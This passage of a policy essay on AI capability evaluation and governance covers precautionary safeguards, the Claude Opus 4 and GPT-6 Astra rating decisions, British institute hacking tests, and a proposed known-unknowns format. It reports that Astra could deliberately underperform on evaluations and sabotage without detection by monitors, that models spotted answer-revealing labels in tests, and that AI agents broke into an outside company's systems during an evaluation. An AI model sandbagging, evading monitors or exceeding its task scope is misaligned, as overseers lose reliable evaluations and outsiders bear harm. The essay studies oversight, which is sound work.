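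The rules also differ in who bears the consequences of not knowing whether a model is dangerous. A developer that adds safeguards to a harmless model pays for them, and its customers put up with refusals and interruptions. Most of the harm from leaving safeguards off a dangerous model falls on outsiders, such as the water company and the people it supplies.

Let *p* be the probability that the model has the ability, *H* the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. The safeguards are worth adding if *pH* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*. For example, safeguards that cost $100 million and would prevent $5 billion of harm are worth adding once *p* exceeds 2%. Waiting until *p* reaches 95% makes sense only if the safeguards cost nearly as much as the harm. Safeguards that cost half as much as the harm would be excessive at *p* = 5%. A developer that considers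 only its own interests will wait too long, because it pays much of *C* and suffers little of *H*.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic applied the precautionary rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time required stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

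Anthropic knew that its models had been improving at tasks related to such weapons, but it did not know whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and it announced that finding out would take more detailed study. It had been able to rule out the capability for every earlier model but could not clearly do so for Opus 4. It therefore released Opus 4 with the Level 3 safeguards, which included classifiers to block dangerous conversations and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic described the step as precautionary and provisional, and might remove the safeguards if later work showed that the model had not crossed the threshold. It ruled out the need for Level 4 safeguards on Opus 4 and for Level 3 safeguards on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

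Anthropic could make this decision without knowing what Opus 4 could do, but it then had to know whether the safeguards worked. The safeguards were the classifiers that did not run on its contractors' platforms until April 2026.

### What OpenAI could not rule out

OpenAI's safety framework, called the Preparedness Framework, has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

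- Without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had Critical cyber capabilities. Internal tests over the previous few days had shown large gains, and the company had reached its conclusion the night before. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

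The framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as after release, so OpenAI had to act immediately. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI would also slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

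OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" as a result of its precautions. Many jobs involving Astra were still on hold. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

The doubt about Astra caused only part of this. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI agents taking a hacking evaluation had broken into an outside company's systems. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI tightened security for all its most capable models. OpenAI's figures therefore do not show the effect of the precautionary rule alone.

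### How OpenAI settled the rating

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI settled on a rating of Critical on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, and concluded that the model's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release during those 25 days. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days after settling the rating.

The strongest evidence came from tests that OpenAI's own experts supervised without giving the model any ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model found and exploited unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system. The experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections. This was a defeater, so before relying on the result they had Astra try again on the official version, where it succeeded after another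 12 hours.

Astra scored 100% on a public test called ExploitBench, but it might have learned about the flaws used in the test during training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed too recently to have been in its training data, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Results from Irregular, an outside company, were less clear. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate on Hard challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully protected target. Seven failures don't rule out the capability, though someone who wanted proof of danger could have cited them as a reason to wait. Even if the seven challenges were a random sample of such problems, the 95% upper limit on the share Astra could solve would be about 35%.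 Irregular also tested without public internet access, while OpenAI's experts gave the model internet access and up to 64 helper agents.

OpenAI gave more weight to its own successes, which is reasonable because a single success shows more about ability than several failures do. It still had to make a judgement, because the first condition specifies "many" systems, and a browser and an operating system are only two.

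A rule requiring proof of the capability might have led to the same safeguards at release, because OpenAI had proof by then. It would have changed the outcome mainly in the 25 days before release, when staff were already using Astra inside the company. OpenAI also tested the model more because it could not rule the capability out, and a company waiting for proof would have had less reason to look for it. Claude Opus 4 is the clearer example of precaution at release, because Anthropic released it without knowing whether it had the dangerous capability in question.

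### The safeguards and who pays for them

OpenAI prepared for criminals misusing Astra and for the model taking harmful actions without permission. To limit misuse, it trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added classifiers that can block its answers, and set stricter limits for accounts it considered high-risk. Automated monitors also check the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task if the model seems to be exceeding its instructions.

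In a test with prompts designed to get past its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten has about a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. The classifiers and account bans have to stop most of the attempts that Astra doesn't refuse.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and some of its sabotage also went undetected. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions, but its ability to evade the monitors makes them weaker evidence that a release is safe.

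The safeguards hinder ordinary users somewhat and security staff much more. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might stop legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to security. Security staff often need to demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will fix it. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such requests with its normal safeguards and 92% for approved users of a programme called Daybreak Blue. A hospital's security team without that access would get almost no help with these demonstrations, even though it is trying to prevent the same harm as the safeguards.

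Once OpenAI had settled the rating, these burdens resulted from a known danger. It had paused work on the model earlier because it did not yet know whether the model was as capable as it feared.

### The British tests of December 2026

On 1 December, an outside body, the British government's AI Security Institute, published much stronger evidence about the second condition. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on the hardest simulated company network used by the institute, which evaluates AI systems. The institute had spent five months building the network, which was well protected and contained no deliberate weak route. The models had to take control of its most sensitive part without human help.

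| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | – | – |

A technical fault unrelated to the model cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Even with so few runs, the institute could be 95% confident that the true success rate on this network was above 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra and above 76% for GPT-6 Astra. A developer following either rule would have to add safeguards after results like these.

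The institute said its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the results show in particular that the models can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. In September, OpenAI had based its description of the rating mainly on the first condition, about flaws in individual systems, so the network tests provided separate evidence for the rating. The tests also showed that the precaution in August had not been a false alarm.

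But a setup error had given the models more access to the network's internal systems than the institute intended. Although they had no passwords, they effectively started as an attacker already inside the network. The results therefore do not show how often the models would succeed from outside, which matters because the second condition requires an attack from start to finish. The institute will test the two starting points separately in the next version of the network. In Merton's terms, it has specified its ignorance by naming the unknown and planning the study that would resolve it.

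*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's own caveats about its tests. The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems were responding to attacks, so the tests do not show whether the models could avoid detection. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, and AISI had switched off one group of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

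The institute tested the models with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. The tests therefore provide a lot of evidence about the models' abilities but none about whether criminals could use those abilities in the public versions. OpenAI's case for release depends on the safeguards. If the company had argued that its models could not take over a well-protected network, these results would have refuted that argument.

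GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. They fit OpenAI's lower rating for that model but do not rule out the capability. The institute noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different prompts.

The timing also limited how much the tests could affect either release. GPT-6 Astra had been available for almost three months when the institute published its results. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, only days before OpenAI launched the model. OpenAI had already decided to treat this family of models as Critical, so it did not need the institute's results to choose its safeguards.

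### Does precaution remove the reason to find out?

A developer that has already added safeguards gains little from a test that confirms the danger. A test that rules out the danger would let the developer drop the safeguards and save money. But if a study like the $1.9 million novice trial has a 10% chance of doing so, it recovers its cost on average only if dropping the safeguards would save more than $19 million. The study would probably also finish too late, after the developer had replaced the model.

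OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology, the level at which a model can help novices create known biological threats, but only as a precaution. Astra had passed the company's indicative thresholds on three of four biology tests, two of which may have become too easy to be informative. Further laboratory studies might change OpenAI's conclusion.

One of the three was a set of 60 questions, about 16 of which Astra refused to answer fully. It got 63% of the 60 right, and OpenAI counted every refusal as a success to get an upper limit of 90%. The threshold was 80%, so the result depended on how OpenAI treated the refusals. The worst-case assumption was probably close to the truth, because Astra got about 86% of the other questions right. OpenAI could have checked by asking the same questions of a version of Astra that does not refuse, which it had and used in its tests of the higher, Critical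 threshold in biology. OpenAI presumably saw less need at the lower threshold, where it was going to apply the safeguards anyway.

However, some of the incentive remains. A developer that has adopted the safeguards for one level still needs to find out whether the model has reached the next, so OpenAI still had to test for Critical ability in biology, and Anthropic had to rule out Level 4 for Opus 4. Burdensome precautions also give a company a reason to find out quickly. OpenAI had paused work on its next major model, and it settled the question about hacking in 25 days. In biology, it already had safeguards in place and could sell Astra with them, and the question was still open at release.

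Precautionary safeguards are most likely to leave the question of a model's capability unanswered when they are cheap and the study needed to answer it is slow. This may be tolerable if the safeguards work, but it is worse for legitimate researchers, who may face unnecessary refusals for years because nobody has a strong enough reason to fund the study.

Waiting for proof still creates a worse incentive, because a developer can then avoid safeguards by testing less.

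### Can a developer move the threshold?

A company could also escape the rule by redefining the threshold once it can no longer rule out a capability. OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework on 18 August, while Astra's rating was still open. It also changed its tests for Critical ability in biology, retiring two and introducing three. It called their thresholds preliminary and expected to change them as it learned more.

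A small change in a threshold can reverse a test's result. On a fourth test, which OpenAI kept, Astra had to predict how well variants of a virus shell would form. It scored 0.528, which is below the preliminary threshold of 0.600 but would have exceeded a threshold of 0.5. OpenAI admitted that setting thresholds for the three new tests was difficult, and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It published those thresholds and Astra's scores together, so readers cannot check whether it chose the thresholds before seeing the scores.

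OpenAI can reply that some tests should be retired. In one of the retired tests, a label in the software revealed the number of correct answers, and some unfinished models had detected it. The other compared designs with another program's predictions instead of laboratory results. OpenAI had begun working on replacements before it tested Astra, and it reported results on the old tests one last time. Astra scored 0% on one, against a threshold of 30%, and 11% on the other, against a threshold of 90%, so replacing the tests did not change the verdict. A rule against all changes would also make developers keep using tests they know are faulty.

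OpenAI kept the same threshold for hacking. It gave the same two conditions on 7 August, when it could not rule them out, and on 1 September, when it decided Astra was Critical. The rating restricted OpenAI less than it might have, because a Critical model can still go on sale if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

That standard leaves the company much more discretion than the threshold does. OpenAI's leaders decided that Astra's safeguards met it, drawing on advice from an internal safety group and a report that the public saw only in summary. A company in this position has little need to redefine a dangerous capability, since it can admit that the model has one and still decide for itself that the safeguards are good enough.

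## How a known-unknowns section could be written and enforced

A known-unknowns section would show outsiders which open questions a decision such as OpenAI's release of Astra depends on. STREAM, the Canadian guidance and the European code do not require such a section. But safety engineers have designed forms for recording doubts about a safety case, and Britain's nuclear regulators have rules for acting on open issues. The format proposed here is a new combination of parts of both, and nobody has tried it on a real evaluation.

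### The fields of a Defeater Card

*Defeater Cards*, from Iowa State University, has the most detailed form, which records a single doubt about a safety case. It draws 16 criteria from 46 papers and groups the form's fields under six questions.

| Heading | Fields | What people record there |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | ID, tag, type, version, date, status | Whether the doubt concerns logic, evidence or context, and whether it is open, mitigated or residual |
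| What? | Affected claim or evidence, description, source | The doubt itself, and how somebody found it |
| Why? | Rationale, assumptions, severity | Why the doubt matters, or why reviewers dismissed it |
| Who? | People, automated tools | The expertise of those who examined it, without their names |
| When? | Trigger, frequency, phase | What sets the problem off, and at what stage of the system's life |
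| Where? | Component, operating conditions | The part of the system and the setting in which the doubt applies |
| How? | Monitoring and mitigation, reliability, limitations, residual risks | The remedy, how well it works and what risk remains |
| Comments | Notes | Anything else |

One of the two worked cards concerns a drone that flies beyond its operator's sight. The claim in its safety case is that the drone reliably detects other aircraft and obstacles. The doubt is that when its sensors disagree, the drone can switch back and forth between "avoid" and "ignore", which happened in 15 of 100 test missions. The remedy stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun. That should help with glare, but it doesn't address radar clutter, another cause listed on the card. A reader can spot this gap because the cause and the remedy are in separate fields.

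The card has no fields for what study would settle the doubt, what that study would cost, or who decides whether the claim can stand in the meantime. The "Who?" fields cover only the people and tools that examined the doubt. The designers have not yet studied how other people use the cards.

### What the decision-maker does not understand

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) adds the concern that a company can now produce a polished safety case, perhaps with AI, that nobody responsible for the decision understands. Barrett also led the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case. Over 12 weeks, a team of four worked through the example of RobotCorp, an imaginary company that wants an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the software for robots that work alongside people.

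The team's table lists 18 defeaters, with the status and severity of each and the claim it counts against. One defeater no longer applied because the team had replaced the claim. The other 17 remained unresolved, with labels such as "Open", "Acknowledged, unresolved" and "Addressed, unresolved". Six had high severity, at least for their own branch of the argument. One of these was that working with the agent might change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways, and the team noted that more evidence could not resolve it.

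These labels show how far the team had got with each doubt, but not what a manager should do about it. The team could not yet justify using the agent, so in the end it limited RobotCorp's decision to whether to pay for more safety controls and more evidence. Withdrawing a claim can take much less work than defending it. The team also removed four doubts about code review by withdrawing the assumption behind them, that human reviewers can outdo the agent.

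The decision-maker also keeps a register of things they do not fully understand. For each item, they judge how well they understand it and whether the decision depends on understanding it. Barrett and colleagues call a gap that does not affect the decision "felicitous ignorance". If the gap does affect the decision, the decision-maker must close it, explain why they can trust somebody else's understanding, or not decide. Merton's two conditions are similar, but they concern what nobody knows rather than what one person does not understand.

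The team devised tests to check these judgements. In one, the decision-maker must explain the decision, what they are confident about and what they do not fully understand in a paragraph for someone with no technical background. An independent person judges the answer. In another, the decision-maker must say what evidence would change the recommendation in either direction, and passes only if each condition is concrete, measurable and relevant to an important claim.

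Nobody has taken these tests yet, but the trial has shown how an empty list can mislead. For one part of the decision, the register contains only "None identified". A note directly below it records the decision-maker's unease that any evaluation may be inadequate if AI systems can deliberately underperform.

### Seven parts and three classes

An entry in a known-unknowns section could have seven parts.

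| Part | What the evaluators write | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Something that a study or a later event could answer | Merton |
| Dependent claim | The exact claim that relies on the answer | *Defeater Cards* |
| Present evidence | What they know so far, for and against | *Defeater Cards* |
| Reversing answer | The result that would make the developer withdraw the claim | The tests devised by Barrett and colleagues |
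| Pre-study | The smallest study that could produce that result | Laboratory practice |
| Cost and time | Money, computing power, staff and days | An addition |
| Who decides | The person or body that rules on the claim | Barrett and colleagues |

The evaluators then put each entry into one of three classes, according to what it does to the claim:

- **Blocks the claim.** A plausible answer would reverse the claim, so the developer cannot make it until somebody has answered the question.
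- **Narrows the claim.** The developer rewords the claim so that it holds whatever the answer turns out to be.
- **To be monitored.** The answer depends on events after release. The developer may make the claim if somebody has assessed and accepted the risk, and if the company could notice a bad answer and act on it in time.

Only the blocking entries are specified ignorance in the full sense. A narrowed claim no longer depends on the question, and a monitored entry is a remaining doubt that somebody keeps checking. If no study can answer a blocking question, such as whether a model deliberately underperformed on its tests, the evaluators write "none known" under "pre-study", and the developer has to narrow the claim or give it up.

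The classes also depend on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor how criminals combine it with new tools, and restrict access if necessary. If anyone can download the model, the company can do neither, so the same open question about new tools blocks the claim.

British nuclear regulators sort open issues in a similar way. ONR and the Environment Agency, which regulates pollution and waste in England, assess a reactor design before anybody builds it. According to the Environment Agency's *GDA Step 1 of the GE Hitachi SMR*, the agency can accept the design, accept it for the time being if issues remain and the company has credible plans for resolving them, or not accept it. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor received interim acceptance in 2011 with 51 issues attached, according to ONR's *AP1000 close out assessment summary*. The Environment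 Agency's *Supplement to the decision document AP1000* quotes one that required Westinghouse to show how it had taken account of the Fukushima accident. That accident happened in March 2011, so nobody could have listed the issue when the assessment began.

Some questions about a nuclear reactor design can't be answered until somebody chooses a site. The Environment Agency's *Management systems for the UK HPR1000 design* explains that the regulators' findings on these questions go to the future operator, along with the assumptions behind the design. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend that AI developers tell business customers under what conditions a safety claim holds. RobotCorp could not rely on Google DeepMind's safety case, partly because that case assumed Google DeepMind's own oversight. RobotCorp also set its limit for unacceptable losses at $10 million, a hundredth of the figure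 that the outside reviewers had used. A doubt that Google DeepMind could accept might therefore prevent one of its customers from making the same safety claim.

### A model that improves with more computing power

An invented example shows how evaluators could write an entry. A developer tests a new model on 100 hacking tasks and allows $100 of computing per task. The model solves 18, and the developer wants to report that it is below the capability threshold, a 50% success rate. An evaluator repeats the test with $200 per task, and the model solves 27.

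Both scores are well below 50, but the trend is a problem. If every doubling of the budget adds nine points, the model needs about 3.6 doublings to gain the 32 points between 18 and 50, so it would cross the threshold at about 12 times the original budget. That is roughly $1,200 per task, which many criminals could afford.

The nine-point gain is itself uncertain. If the evaluators treat all the runs as independent, they can use a formula that *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives for comparing two scores. The standard error of the gain is

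√(0.18 × 0.82/100 + 0.27 × 0.73/100) ≈ 0.059

The 95% interval for the gain (plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from −2.5 to +20.5 points. At the upper end, the model crosses the threshold after about 1.6 doublings, or about 3 times the original budget. At the lower end, extra computing does not help and the model never crosses the threshold.

The evaluator could have reduced this uncertainty by continuing the unfinished attempts instead of starting again. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing scores question by question when two models answer the same questions, and the same reasoning applies to one model with two budgets. With continued attempts, the model would have kept its 18 successes and added nine. The Wilson interval for a gain of 9 out of 100 is 4.8 to 16.2 points, which puts the crossing between about 4 and 100 times the original budget. The usual normal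 approximation would give 3.4 to 14.6 points, which makes the model look safer, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

None of these intervals covers the biggest doubt, which is whether later doublings will add as much as the first. Experience with hacking tasks suggests that they might. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance rose by a similar amount each time the computing budget grew by the same factor, and the researchers saw no levelling off. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked at ten models' results on 71 hacking tasks. All ten were still improving at the largest budget, 50 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.)

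Scores on other tests did level off. McFadyen and colleagues found that nearly doubling the budget on one programming test added only 0.3 points, and that scores on a set of medical questions barely rose beyond the usual budget. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested smaller models and reported that accuracy on mathematics competition problems peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell. AISI's *More compute, more capability* lists as an open question whether evaluators can predict high-budget results from cheaper runs.

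The evaluators therefore have to run the larger test, because their threat model includes criminals who would spend up to $1,600 on a task, or 16 times the original budget. If they saved the 73 unsolved attempts from the second test, they can resume them at twice the original budget and continue to 16 times. This costs $102,200 (73 × 14 × $100), or less if some attempts succeed early. If an attempt takes three hours at the original budget, the extra work takes 42 hours with all the attempts running at once.

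The evaluators can also decide beforehand what the result will mean. The upper end of the 95% interval is just below 50% if the model solves 40 tasks and just above 50% if it solves 41, so they cannot rule out the capability if it solves 41 or more.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the model solve half of these tasks if an attacker spends up to $1,600 on each? |
| Dependent claim | "The model is below the threshold for criminals who spend up to $1,600 per task." |
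| Present evidence | 18 of 100 solved at $100 and 27 at $200. A constant gain would reach 50 at about $1,200 per task, or near $300 at the upper end of the 95% interval. Gains may shrink or stop, although they continued in similar hacking tests. |
| Reversing answer | 41 or more tasks solved at $1,600 or less |
| Pre-study | Continue the 73 unsolved attempts up to $1,600 each |
| Cost and time | At most $102,200; about two days |
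| Who decides | The head of safety, after an outside reviewer has checked the logs |
| Class | Blocks the claim |

Until the result is in, the developer can defend a narrower claim: "With these tools and up to $200 of computing per task, the model solves fewer than half of tasks like these." This claim has good support, since the 95% interval for 27 successes out of 100 is about 19% to 36%. But the claim does not justify releasing the model without safeguards, because the criminals in the threat model can spend eight times as much.

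Even a good result at $1,600 would leave some questions open. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the largest budget into ten separate attempts, instead of one long one, raised the average success rate on a broad test of expert knowledge from 42% to 61%. The evaluators should either try both methods or limit the claim to the one they used. The price of computing may also fall. If it halves in a year, $1,600 will then buy 32 times as much computing as the original budget buys today, so the developer should monitor the price and repeat the test when necessary. It also has to repeat the test for its next model, because newer models usually benefit more from a large budget.

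### Evasion, hazards and delay

Developers could fill in the form with stock phrases. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230* criticised BAE Systems for leaving many hazards in the aircraft's safety case "Open" and "Unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation of "further work". *Defeater Cards* similarly criticises published defeaters that amount to "Unless it doesn't work." A form that requires a reversing answer makes such phrases easy to reject. A developer could still choose a reversing answer that it expects never to see, such as 95 tasks out of 100. In the computing example, a reviewer could catch this by recalculating the limit from the threshold. An entry about whether the threat model is complete is harder to check, because no number follows from it.

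A long list of trivial entries could hide a serious one. *Defeater Cards* calls this "defeater hacking" and suggests several remedies, including automatically searching logs and past failures for defeaters. Another remedy is to have reviewers write down the weakest parts of the argument before they see the developer's assessment, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends. If their worst doubt is missing from the developer's list, or appears near the bottom as something to monitor, the developer has to explain why. This still fails if the developer and the reviewers miss the same problem.

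Some entries would help attackers. If a developer publishes "Do our classifiers work in Welsh?", a criminal can try Welsh the same day. When the pre-study is this quick, the developer should finish it and fix any problem before publishing the entry. For slower questions, it could give the full entry to a regulator and tell the public only that it has withheld a blocking entry about its classifiers. Nuclear companies already publish partial documents. General Nuclear System Limited's *Final Submissions* (2022) explains that the company followed official guidance in deciding which sensitive parts of its reactor documents to remove. An AI company would have more reason to abuse this freedom, because an embarrassing entry can look much like a dangerous one. Someone outside the company should therefore approve what it withholds.

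The list might also never end, because each answer tends to raise new questions. The second part of the format limits this, since a question belongs on the list only if a plausible answer would reverse a claim in the report. If blocking entries keep accumulating, the claim is probably too broad. The RobotCorp team stopped developing parts of its argument once it found serious defeaters, and looked for a different decision or better controls instead. Even a long list can be worked through, though. Westinghouse's 51 issues took years of work, but the regulators finished assessing its answers.

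Delay and cost are more serious objections. General Nuclear System Limited's *The GDA process* puts the assessment of the UK HPR1000 reactor at five years, by which time any AI model would be long out of date. Some pre-studies are very expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that a testing company was asked for a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. The company would have to buy information about the flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, so a test with 20 flaws would cost $1–2 million. It would also be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

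A blocking entry delays only the claim. Under the precautionary rule, the developer can still release the model with strong safeguards, and has to wait only if it lacks adequate safeguards or wants to release the model without them. Writing down the cost and time also shows which delays are reasonable. Spending two days and $102,200 is reasonable for an answer about a major new model, while a year-long study would mostly benefit later models.

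The format does not record what would be lost by waiting, and it probably should. In the RobotCorp trial, one team member admitted to not understanding at all what would be lost by declining or delaying use of the agent, although the decision depended on it.

### Who should be able to reject a claim

Having developers review their own lists takes the fewest resources. Their staff know the model best and can start before the model is finished. Writing the list also helps them find gaps in their own understanding. Barrett and colleagues report that this happened to members of the RobotCorp team when they filled in the register, even though they had built the safety case themselves. But the people who write the list usually work for managers who want to release the model, and nothing happens if they leave out a question or answer it badly.

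Outside reviewers are more likely to ask awkward questions, but they need to see the evidence. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ. *The Nimrod Review* found that BAE Systems deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open, and gave QinetiQ and the military customer the misleading impression that the work was complete. An outside reviewer with a full list of the open hazards would have been much harder to mislead.

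AI evaluators have a similar problem. Some told Axios that they now get days rather than weeks with a new model. They often share a single connection with other testers, and limits on its use can rule out large tests like the one in the computing example. Developers also give this access voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," said Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher. A reviewer who depends on a company's goodwill may hesitate to call a question blocking, and the company can ignore a reviewer who calls it blocking anyway.

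A regulator could enforce the list if it had the power to reject the claim "this model is below the threshold" while a blocking question remained unanswered. The developer would then have to treat the model as above the threshold and apply the stronger safeguards. This power would be milder than Barnett and Thiergart's halting rule. It would also give developers a reason to fund pre-studies, since only an answer would free them from the stronger safeguards. The European AI Office can already restrict models, but it has no list of blocking questions to act on.

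A regulator would need staff who can recognise a missing question, and either enough computing power to repeat a pre-study or the money to pay somebody else to do so. The law would also have to settle what happens when the regulator is slow. If a claim stands until the regulator rejects it, an understaffed office will in effect approve every claim it has no time to review. If a claim counts only once the regulator has accepted it, developers will have to keep safeguards on some harmless models while they wait. The second rule is safer for the public, and it gives developers a reason to want a regulator with enough staff.
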